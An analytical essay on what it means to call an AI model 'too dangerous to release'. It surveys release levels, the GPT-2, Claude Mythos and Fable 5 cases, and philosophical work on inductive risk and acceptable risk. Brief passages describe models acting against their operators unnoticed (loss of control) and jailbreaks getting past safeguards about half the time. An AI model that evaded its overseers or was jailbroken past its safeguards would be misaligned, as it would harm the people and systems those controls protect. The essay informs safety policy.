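# Is an AI model "too dangerous to release"? Why the answer is a judgement and how to test it

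## What does it mean to withhold a model as too dangerous?

A large AI model is a file of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that a developer has adjusted by training on text, images and other data. Deciding to train a model is separate from deciding to let other people use it. Companies that train capable models usually sell access to them, but occasionally a company withholds one or limits it to a few users, saying that wider use would do too much harm. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding ways to break into software. A claim of danger is a claim that releasing a given model, in a given way and at a given time, would be too dangerous.

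### What counts as release

A developer can release a model to varying degrees. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the division between released and unreleased models "a false dichotomy" and instead uses a scale from Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Her paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), distinguishes six levels. At the most closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the model, and the public may not know that it exists. The next levels are staged release, in which the developer releases the model in steps; hosted access, through the developer's own website or app; access through a programming interface (an API), which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers; and downloadable weights. At the most open level, the developer publishes everything, including training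 data and code. Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it describes a schedule, while the other five levels describe kinds of access. Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate choice, since a developer can offer an app, an API or a download to the whole public or only to people it has approved.

Disputes about danger mostly concern four positions on this scale.

Open weights are the most permissive form of release. Anyone with the hardware can download the model, run it privately, modify it and disable safety controls such as content filters. The developer cannot see what people do with the model or take the file back. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, call this an "access ratchet", because wider access to a technology generally cannot be undone. Access can also widen by accident. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered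 its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days later. Open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models and links them to many incidents of misuse.

General availability means that anyone who signs up or pays can use the model through an app or an API, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and withdraw the model. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply with a government order only by disabling the model for every customer. An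 order to Anthropic could not have had that effect if the weights had been public.

Under restricted access, the developer approves each organisation or person who uses the model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic later added many companies and nonprofits that maintain software on which other organisations depend. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to offer a comparable model only to a small set of companies. Solaiman points out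 that approved users can share passwords or screens with others, and that the developer cannot fully monitor this.

The last position is internal use only, where only the developer's own staff work with the model. An example is a model that Anthropic has described only as "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps with little supervision), and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic's stated reason was that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and never intends to release. The fact that a model is unreleased therefore doesn't prove that anyone thinks it is dangerous.

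A developer that withholds a model seldom refuses every kind of access to it. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 on the day it announced the model, and within three months it was sharing the full version with partners in AI and security research. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement, and some of the world's largest companies then got access too.

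By the summer of 2026, developers had also begun to withhold some of a model's capabilities. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day in June, are the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which blocks or reroutes requests in certain risky fields, while a small group of security organisations got Mythos 5, with some of those restrictions lifted. OpenAI announced a similar split for its model Astra in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes a broad release in which only trusted testers would at first get the strongest cybersecurity capabilities. A newspaper could accurately report either that the developer had released such a model or that it was withholding it.

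### The harms and the safeguards

Four harms recur in these decisions: cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass deception and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, covers all four, and Anthropic had outside groups test Mythos Preview for close equivalents of each.

In cybersecurity, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Defenders routinely look for vulnerabilities so they can fix them. This makes the capability hard to restrict, because a bank's security team and people trying to rob the bank can use the same search.

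Developers usually assess biological and chemical weapons together. The concern is how much a model helps someone who could not otherwise succeed in making or using them. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic separates two levels. At the lower level, a model gives people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help in making and using known weapons. The higher level involves expert-backed teams and new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

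The worry about GPT-2 was that people would use it to deceive others on a large scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) as possible misuses.

Loss of control differs from the other three because it needs no malicious user. The fear is that a model will act against the wishes of the people running it, and that they won't notice or won't be able to stop it. Such a model could do damage without leaving the company, so withholding it from the public deals with only part of the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson made the general point to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Before Anthropic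 let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, it held a 24-hour review, its first of that kind, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems.

Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, which block or reroute dangerous requests. Some are built in through training, which makes the model decline certain tasks, while others run outside the model. Fable 5, for instance, runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests caught would be harmless.

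A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and says that it is probably impossible to make any model immune to both. There is independent evidence for this in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Those tests covered models older than Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic describes as its strongest yet. Still, the danger of a release depends on how well the safeguards hold as well as on what the model can do, so a claim of danger that was right in April may be wrong in June if the safeguards have improved.

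### Who decides, and on what documents

The developer normally decides whether to withhold a model. Solaiman observed in 2023 that no standards body existed to define a responsible release, and that developers largely determined how to release their own systems. This had not changed much by October 2026, when *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) described the main release schemes in the literature, from staged release to controlled interfaces, as decisions that a developer makes about its own product. Governments have occasionally intervened, as with the order that shut down Fable 5. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also faced a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

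Three kinds of document matter most for understanding a developer's decision. Capability evaluations record tests of what the model can do, including automated benchmarks, trials of how much it helps people with a dangerous task, and attempts by outside experts to make it behave harmfully. The system card is a public report that presents these results, describes the risks and explains the release decision. The safety framework is a set of rules that the developer writes and publishes in advance, stating which precautions dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and outsiders, including government bodies, contribute test results. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the new model changes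 the company's assessment of risk.

A developer's safety framework sometimes comes close to settling whether to withhold a model, but a developer may also withhold one for other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its framework. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of what its tests had revealed about hacking. A footnote in the model's system card states that the decision not to make it generally available did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the card concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low".

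### The main cases

- **GPT-2, 14 February to November 2019.** OpenAI published a small version and kept back the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, citing concerns about malicious use. It then released larger versions in steps and, OpenAI having kept to its staged plan for nine months, the full weights in November.
- **Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026.** Anthropic announced the model and limited it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.
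- **Claude Fable 5, 9 June to 1 July 2026.** Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. It shut the model down on 12 June after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them.
- **Unreleased models, 24 November 2026.** Mills reported, on the word of more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies for good, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

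Developers' own statements are narrower than the phrase "too dangerous to release". The Decoder attributes that phrase to OpenAI, in quotation marks, but it does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. There, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". In a passage from the Mythos Preview announcement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Anthropic said that it did not plan to make the model generally available, but that it eventually wanted users to be able to safely deploy models of the same class at scale. Both statements concern a particular model and a particular kind of access, and both leave room for a different answer later. The phrase omits these limits and doesn't specify how much harm the speaker expects, how likely that harm is, or how much would be acceptable. What is someone asserting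 when they say that a model is too dangerous to release, and could anyone check it?

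## Which parts of the claim are facts, and which are judgements?

Someone who says that a model is too dangerous to release is making at least five claims at once:

1. The developer has withheld the model.
2. The model can do a certain thing, such as find and exploit flaws in widely used software.
3. Releasing it would, with some probability, lead to a certain harm.
4. Releasing it would turn out worse than the alternatives, such as releasing it later, to fewer people or with stronger safeguards.
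5. The difference is larger than anyone should accept.

An outsider can check whether a developer has withheld a model, and testers can find out much of what the model can do. Any claim about what would happen after a release is a forecast. Comparing release with its alternatives requires several forecasts and a way to weigh good outcomes against bad ones. Deciding how much danger is too much is a value judgement.

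Even the observable claims need care. Whether Anthropic withheld the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 depends on whether "the model" includes its safeguards. A capability test can show that a model is able to write a working exploit, but if the model fails, the testers learn only that they could not get it to succeed with the prompts, tools and time they had.

The forecast of harm is harder to check, because if a model is withheld, nobody sees what its release would have caused. Releasing the model also provides little evidence when the predicted harm is unlikely. Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance of a major attack, releases the model anyway, and no attack follows. If the estimate was correct, there was a 98% chance of no attack, so the outcome is very weak evidence against the estimate.

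The comparison with alternatives depends partly on what attackers could get from other tools anyway, and partly on how much good the model would do and for whom. A developer can write the limit into its safety framework in advance, but somebody still has to choose it.

### Measuring risk and judging safety

The distinction between how large a danger is and whether it is acceptable is much older than AI. *Of Acceptable Risk* (Lowrance, 1976) covers the two questions in separate chapters, "Measuring risk" and "Judging safety". The book came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences, and its influential definition of safety is quoted by Mitcham in *Risk and Safety*: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." By this definition, two countries could measure the same risk from a pesticide, and one could call it safe while the other banned it, without either misreading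 the data.

Harold Davis wrote in *Public safety*, a 1976 editorial about the book in the magazine *Physics Today*, that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety. Once they have made the risks known, he argued, the public or its representatives must decide whether to accept them.

Mitcham records two criticisms of the definition. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, pointed out that people can only judge a risk acceptable if they know enough about it. The developer of an unreleased model holds most of the evidence, so a public that accepts or rejects the risk is largely relying on the developer's account. Langdon Winner, a critic of technology, objected to treating safety as a matter of acceptable risk at all. Safety campaigners once had the clear goal of removing particular hazards, and Winner argued that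 this approach replaces that goal with weighing and comparing things on which there is no simple consensus. Winner's objection holds wherever someone can remove the hazard, for instance by repairing vulnerable software before attackers get the model. But some risk usually remains after the repairs, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

### How sure is sure enough?

Davis's division of labour gives experts a purely factual job. More than twenty years earlier, Rudner (1953) had argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the job cannot be purely factual. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question.

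Rudner argued that we would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they pick a significance level. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

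Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Developers of AI models take this risk whenever they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that its safeguards will hold. OpenAI faced it when it could not rule out a "critical" level of capability in Astra. Test results can't determine how much evidence is enough to rule something out, and a company that fears a disaster more than a delay will require more.

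Experts could avoid making this judgement by reporting how likely the harm is and leaving the decision to others. Jeffrey (1956) argued for this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a reply to Rudner. Suppose that a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. For Jeffrey, whether the scientist should accept that the whole batch is free of active virus depends on what the vaccine is for. The same probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should neither accept nor reject it, but give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each of them decide.

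To decide, each of them would multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the higher total, usually called the expected value. Jeffrey called this rule the Bayes criterion.

### One forecast and two decisions

Under Jeffrey's proposal, experts would state the chance that an AI model leads to an attack, and others would decide whether to release it. Suppose Ruth and Ben agree that releasing a certain model would raise the chance of a major cyberattack by 2 percentage points compared with withholding it. They also agree that the benefits of release are worth 100 units, where a unit can be any measure they both accept, such as a million dollars. But they disagree about how bad the attack would be. Ruth puts the harm at 10,000 units and Ben puts it at 3,000.

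| | Ruth | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of release | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of an attack | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected harm (2% of the cost) | 200 | 60 |
| Net value of release | −100 | +40 |
| Decision | Withhold | Release |
| Break-even probability | 1% | 3.3% |

If *B* is the benefit of release, *H* the harm from an attack and *p* the added probability of an attack, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. It equals the benefit when *p* is *B*/*H*, the break-even probability, and above that point release does more harm than good. The break-even probability is 1% for Ruth (100/10,000) and about 3.3% for Ben (100/3,000). The forecast of 2% lies between the two, so Ruth will say that the model is too dangerous to release and Ben will say that it isn't. Neither has made a mistake about the model, and a further test won't resolve their disagreement if it leaves the forecast at 2%.

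Ruth and Ben might also use different rules. The example assumes that both will release the model whenever the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. But Ben could believe that a company has no right to impose more than a 1% chance of a major attack on people who have not agreed to it, whatever the benefit. He would then withhold the model even though he expects release to do more good than harm. So the claim about an acceptable limit is separate from the claim that release is worse than the alternatives.

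A still more cautious rule, minimax, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the attack happens, release leaves Ruth 9,900 units worse off and Ben 2,900. Withholding leaves both at zero, so under this rule both would withhold the model, even if the chance of an attack were one in a billion. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general rule, but allowed that the greatest possible caution was sometimes wise, though he said nobody had a good account of when. People who argue about AI disasters still disagree about when such caution is wise, and a more precise forecast wouldn't settle that disagreement.

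### Are the probabilities themselves free of values?

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's response. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and so has already decided that the evidence for that number is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. But he admitted that this was among the most serious difficulties for his view, and that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that his view looked nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without saying how probable they are.

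*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) shows that the exchange matters in practice, because scientists make choices about error long before they have a probability to report. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had fed rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years and looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the slides of the female rats' livers. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings produced different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists also disagreed among themselves, and settled the disputed slides by majority vote. After their reading, the state of Maine relaxed its rules on dioxins.

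A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer will raise some false alarms, which may lead to needless and expensive regulation, while one who counts none will miss some cancers, which may leave the public exposed to more dioxin than is safe. Pathologists have to make this choice however closely they examine the slides. They couldn't avoid it by working without knowing which rats had received dioxin, because the higher doses had damaged the livers in ways they could recognise. The risk figure that reached a regulator therefore already depended on somebody's decision about which mistake to prefer.

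People who test AI models also have to judge borderline cases. An exploit may work only after the tester has switched off one of the target's defences. An answer about growing a virus may be correct except for one missing step. If the testers count such cases as successes, the model looks more dangerous and the forecast of harm rises.

Douglas thought that values may help decide how much evidence to ask for, or which way to lean on a doubtful case, but that they do not count as evidence. Wanting a model to be safe, or to look impressively dangerous, is no reason to believe that it is safe or dangerous. I don't think her argument completely defeats Jeffrey's, because a developer that publishes its raw results and scoring rules lets other people count the doubtful cases differently and see how much the answer changes. Rudner himself recommended something similar. He thought that scientists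 become more objective by being precise about their value judgements, and that they lose control of part of their method when they make those judgements without noticing.

### Questions that no test can answer

In many cases experts could not work out the 2%, however careful they were, though the discussion so far has assumed they could. Weinberg (1972), writing about nuclear power in *Science and Trans-Science*, gave the name "trans-scientific" to questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer.

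One of Weinberg's examples was the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, slightly less than the yearly dose that regulators then allowed, might raise the mutation rate in mice by half of one percent. Checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice for 95% confidence, or 195 million for 60%. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimated it by listing the ways components could fail and combining the known failure rates, which gave figures of around one in ten million per reactor per year. But they could not prove that they had listed every kind of failure, and they could not check the estimate by running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

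He also doubted that social science could ever predict what a particular person would do. It is better at predicting the average behaviour of large groups. Yet in the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to guess how one man, Khrushchev, would react.

A forecast of the effects of releasing a model can run into both problems, because a major attack is rare and depends on what a few people decide to do. Analysts can't release the same model a thousand times and count the attacks. They can measure some of the components, such as how often the model produces a working exploit and how often its safeguards stop a request, and combine them as the reactor engineers did, but they may still miss a way for things to go wrong. An honest forecast in Ruth and Ben's case might therefore be "somewhere between 0.5% and 4%". That range includes both of their break-even points, so neither of them could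 tell from the forecast alone what to do.

The word "judgement" covers two things here. A forecast is a judgement because the evidence is incomplete, although there is a fact about what would happen. A limit on acceptable risk is a judgement because it depends on what people care about, and it would remain one even if they knew everything about the model. Weinberg thought experts had a duty to tell the public clearly what science cannot answer. He complained that in the bitter dispute over low doses of radiation, neither side had been quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved.

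### Words that describe and judge at once

Part of the difficulty is the word "dangerous". Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "courageous" thick because they describe and evaluate at the same time. If we call an act courageous, we mean that someone faced danger and that this was admirable. Similarly, if we call a model dangerous, we mean that it may cause harm and that there is reason to be careful.

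In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova (2018) calls findings that use such words mixed claims, meaning claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable rests on a value judgement. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Some psychologists measure well-being by how people feel, others by how satisfied they are with their lives, and others by how well they function. Even when the evidence about commuting is excellent, anyone who reports the finding has taken a view on what a good life is.

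This problem differs from Rudner's because perfect evidence would remove the risk of error but not the value judgement in "well-being". The word "harm" in a forecast about an AI model also contains a value judgement. Before anyone can say how likely a major attack is, they have to decide whether "major" depends on the money lost, the number of people who die because hospitals lose their computers, or the theft of private records. Someone who counts only money can arrive at a different probability for the same model than someone who also counts stolen records.

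Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replied that researchers can take the values out by stating their findings as conditionals. They would say "if we define the term in this way, then the following is true", an approach that goes back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. For example, someone could say that if a major attack is one that costs more than a billion dollars, then releasing this model adds a 2% chance of one. People who reject that definition can still agree that the statement is true, or show that it is false.

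Alexandrova had considered this approach and rejected it. She argued that somebody still has to choose which definitions are worth studying, and that leaving the choice to philosophers or politicians wastes what researchers have learned about what matters to people. Peters answered that philosophers and politicians who did their jobs properly would ask the researchers. He seems right to me, at least for readers who take in the whole sentence, but conditions tend to get lost. The phrase "too dangerous to release" is a long conditional statement with all its conditions left out.

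### Could the claim simply be true or false?

Peters's method also supports the best argument against calling the claim a judgement at all. Ruth counts an attack as a loss of 10,000 units and release as a gain of 100, and she thinks the right choice is the one with the higher expected value. If we accept these values, a model that adds a 2% chance of an attack is too dangerous to release, because the expected loss is 200 units, and anyone who denies this has made a mistake. Similarly, when an engineer says that a lorry is too heavy for a bridge, nobody calls this only an opinion, even though it relies on a load limit and whoever set that limit had to decide how much risk of collapse to allow.

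For some dangers, people hardly need to settle their values first. A model might give anyone who asked a working recipe for a pandemic virus, with an even chance that someone would use it and kill millions of people. If the benefit of release is 100 units, release is the better choice only for someone who rates the harm of the disaster below 200. Ruth's and Ben's ratings of the harm from a cyberattack differ by a factor of more than three. Their ratings of the pandemic could differ by a factor of a thousand, and both would still withhold the model as long as neither rating was below 200. One of Alexandrova's rules for handling mixed claims is to check whether the result changes when people bring different values to it. Here it doesn't, so calling the model's danger "just a judgement" would be misleading.

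This argument works for the imagined virus model, and I think it also shows that a claim of danger can be true or false once its standard is clear. But it may not cover the models that companies have actually withheld. OpenAI had doubts about its own decision on GPT-2, and Anthropic estimated that the catastrophic risk from Claude Mythos Preview was low, whereas the imagined model has an even chance of causing millions of deaths.

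Fixing the values also doesn't settle whose values they should be. A public authority usually sets or approves the load limit on a bridge. When a company says its own model is too dangerous, it may be using a limit that it chose itself and did not state. The arithmetic is correct for anyone who shares Ruth's values, but it gives Ben no reason to adopt them.

Very large harms can also lead people with different values to the same decision, yet leave them arguing about a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose that Ruth rates the harm of an attack at 10 million units and Ben at 3 million. Their break-even probabilities fall to 0.001% and about 0.0033%, so a forecast anywhere near 2% would now lead both of them to withhold the model. But if the attack is also very unlikely, they need to know whether its chance is closer to one in ten thousand or one in a million, and no test can determine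 that. Weinberg described such a dispute among reactor experts. Everyone who had studied the matter agreed that all the safety rods in a reactor were extremely unlikely to fail at once, but some said that such a failure was too improbable to take seriously, and others would not go that far.

### Why a judgement is not just an opinion

A judgement can still be wrong, and other people can show that it is. The model may be unable to do what the developer says it can. The person judging may have multiplied the numbers incorrectly or forgotten an alternative. Judgements can also be inconsistent. If Ruth withholds one model because of a 2% chance of an attack and then releases another with the same benefits and risk, she has to point to a difference between them or admit that one decision was a mistake.

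Values are also open to criticism. Jeffrey noted that someone can follow the Bayes criterion perfectly and still be unreasonable if the beliefs or values they put into it were unreasonable. Ben may have arrived at 3,000 units by adding up only the losses to companies. If someone points out that a major attack would also shut down hospitals, he may raise his figure to include that harm without changing his basic principles.

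New evidence can end the disagreement. If better tests cut the forecast from 2% to 0.5%, Ruth's expected harm falls to 50 units and Ben's to 15, and both will release the model. If the forecast rises to 4%, their expected harms rise to 400 and 120 units, and both will withhold it. They disagree only while the forecast is between 1% and 3.3%, where the decision depends on their values.

Engineers work with this kind of judgement every day. As Weinberg described it, an engineer who is unsure how a new alloy will stretch under load makes the part thicker than it probably needs to be. The extra material costs money, so engineers have a good reason to learn enough about the alloy to make the part thinner.

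Sometimes they can also shrink the risk until the argument no longer matters. American regulators originally let nuclear plants expose groups of people living nearby to an average of up to 170 millirems a year, and scientists disagreed about whether this was safe. Then engineers built reactors that emitted a hundredth of that or less. By Weinberg's account, this resolved the controversy over the standard, although nobody had found out what 170 millirems would do. Better safeguards could do the same for Ruth and Ben. If they cut the added chance of an attack from 2% to 0.02%, Ruth's estimate of the expected harm would drop to 2 units and Ben's to 0.6. The two could then agree to release the model while still disagreeing about how bad an attack would be.

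## Was OpenAI wrong to withhold GPT-2?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. A model that does this well can also write, by repeatedly adding a likely next word to the text it is given. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* reprints a sample that starts with two human-written sentences about the theft of a train carriage full of nuclear material in Cincinnati. GPT-2 continued with a plausible news report, including a statement from an invented US energy secretary.

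GPT-2 was also unreliable. OpenAI reported that getting a good sample took a few tries, that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

### How a doubt became a headline

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it had evidence for only part of the claim that releasing it would be dangerous. It could show that the model wrote convincing text, and its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that testers had quickly found it easy to produce malicious-looking content (*An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish*). But OpenAI only listed misuses it could "imagine", without estimating how likely or how harmful they were, and it set no limit on acceptable risk.

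OpenAI was also modest about what withholding the model would achieve. It acknowledged that some researchers could build a similar model and publish it. It hoped to limit their number at first and give other researchers time to discuss what to publish. It promised to discuss the decision publicly again after six months.

The press was less tentative. The World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (2019) attributed the belief to the scientists, and in November The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) attributed the words to OpenAI. But the phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's February announcement or in its posts from May, August or November 2019. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that it had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. It said it was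 not completely sure that the model was safe, and was more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2. In Rudner's terms, OpenAI wanted more evidence of safety but had not concluded that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion. It had emailed selected journalists under embargo, and the email mixed a description of GPT-2 with a discussion of whether developers should release such models at all. The worry in the headlines also had a basis, because anyone who reads that a company is withholding a model for fear of misuse will infer that the company thinks release is too risky, at least for now.

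### What OpenAI learned in nine months

In May OpenAI adopted staged release, so that it could look for harm between one version of GPT-2 and the next. (It first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected them.)

| Public release in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not in the study |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
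| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The report is OpenAI's full account of its own decision, although outside researchers ran some of the studies. Irene Solaiman, who later devised the scale of release levels, worked at OpenAI at the time.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran the credibility study. They took the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and OpenAI generated 300 continuations of it with each of the three larger models. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. About 200 people per model then read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score out of 10. The difference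 in scores between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away.

OpenAI gave the small final increase in score, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. This is a fair argument about marginal risk, since anyone who wanted to produce fake news could already use the 774-million-parameter version. But that version was available only because OpenAI had released it in August. The full model scored 0.84 higher than the May version, and most of that increase came with the August release. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one could end up releasing almost anything if it took enough steps.

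The results on detection were less encouraging. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but said this was not good enough to rely on alone and that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. For example, if a forum received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was wrong about 5% of each kind would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 by real people. About five out of six flagged posts would therefore be genuine. People misusing GPT-2 could also make detection harder by training it further on text of their own. When OpenAI's researchers did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of their earlier detection methods fell to 76%, where guessing would have scored 50%.

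Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested one misuse. They further trained four copies of GPT-2, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, and had each copy complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The copies used the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the right ideology, although the white supremacist copy produced a few lines arguing against Christianity. GROVER, a widely used detector, missed most of this text. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged posts from one group would be good grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but it did not measure whether the propaganda would persuade anyone or whether any extremist group wanted to use the model.

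To look for misuse, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The participants seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, which would mean that the warning itself had attracted potential misusers. They also admitted that they could not see what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

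### The objections

*OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recalls that some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement but that no researcher he knew of had. The press embargo shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, but not that it disbelieved its own warning. A pure stunt would hardly have needed nine months of studies.

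Others thought the worry was overblown. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. His joke doesn't address OpenAI's concern, which was that a propagandist who would otherwise have to pay human writers could produce deceptive text much more cheaply with a model.

The EFF, a digital rights group, made a better criticism. It argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried risks, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. Clark (2024) came to agree with much of this, writing in *Import AI 375*, in a retrospective five years later, that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify including each misuse on its list. For example, it had compared synthetic news with real news, but it had no experiment to support the claim that people would use GPT-2 to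 impersonate others online.

Academics also objected that OpenAI was shutting them out. OpenAI responded by giving Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin access to its larger models. This answered only part of the complaint, because the standard agreement that OpenAI published required partners to submit their findings for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. Partners also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

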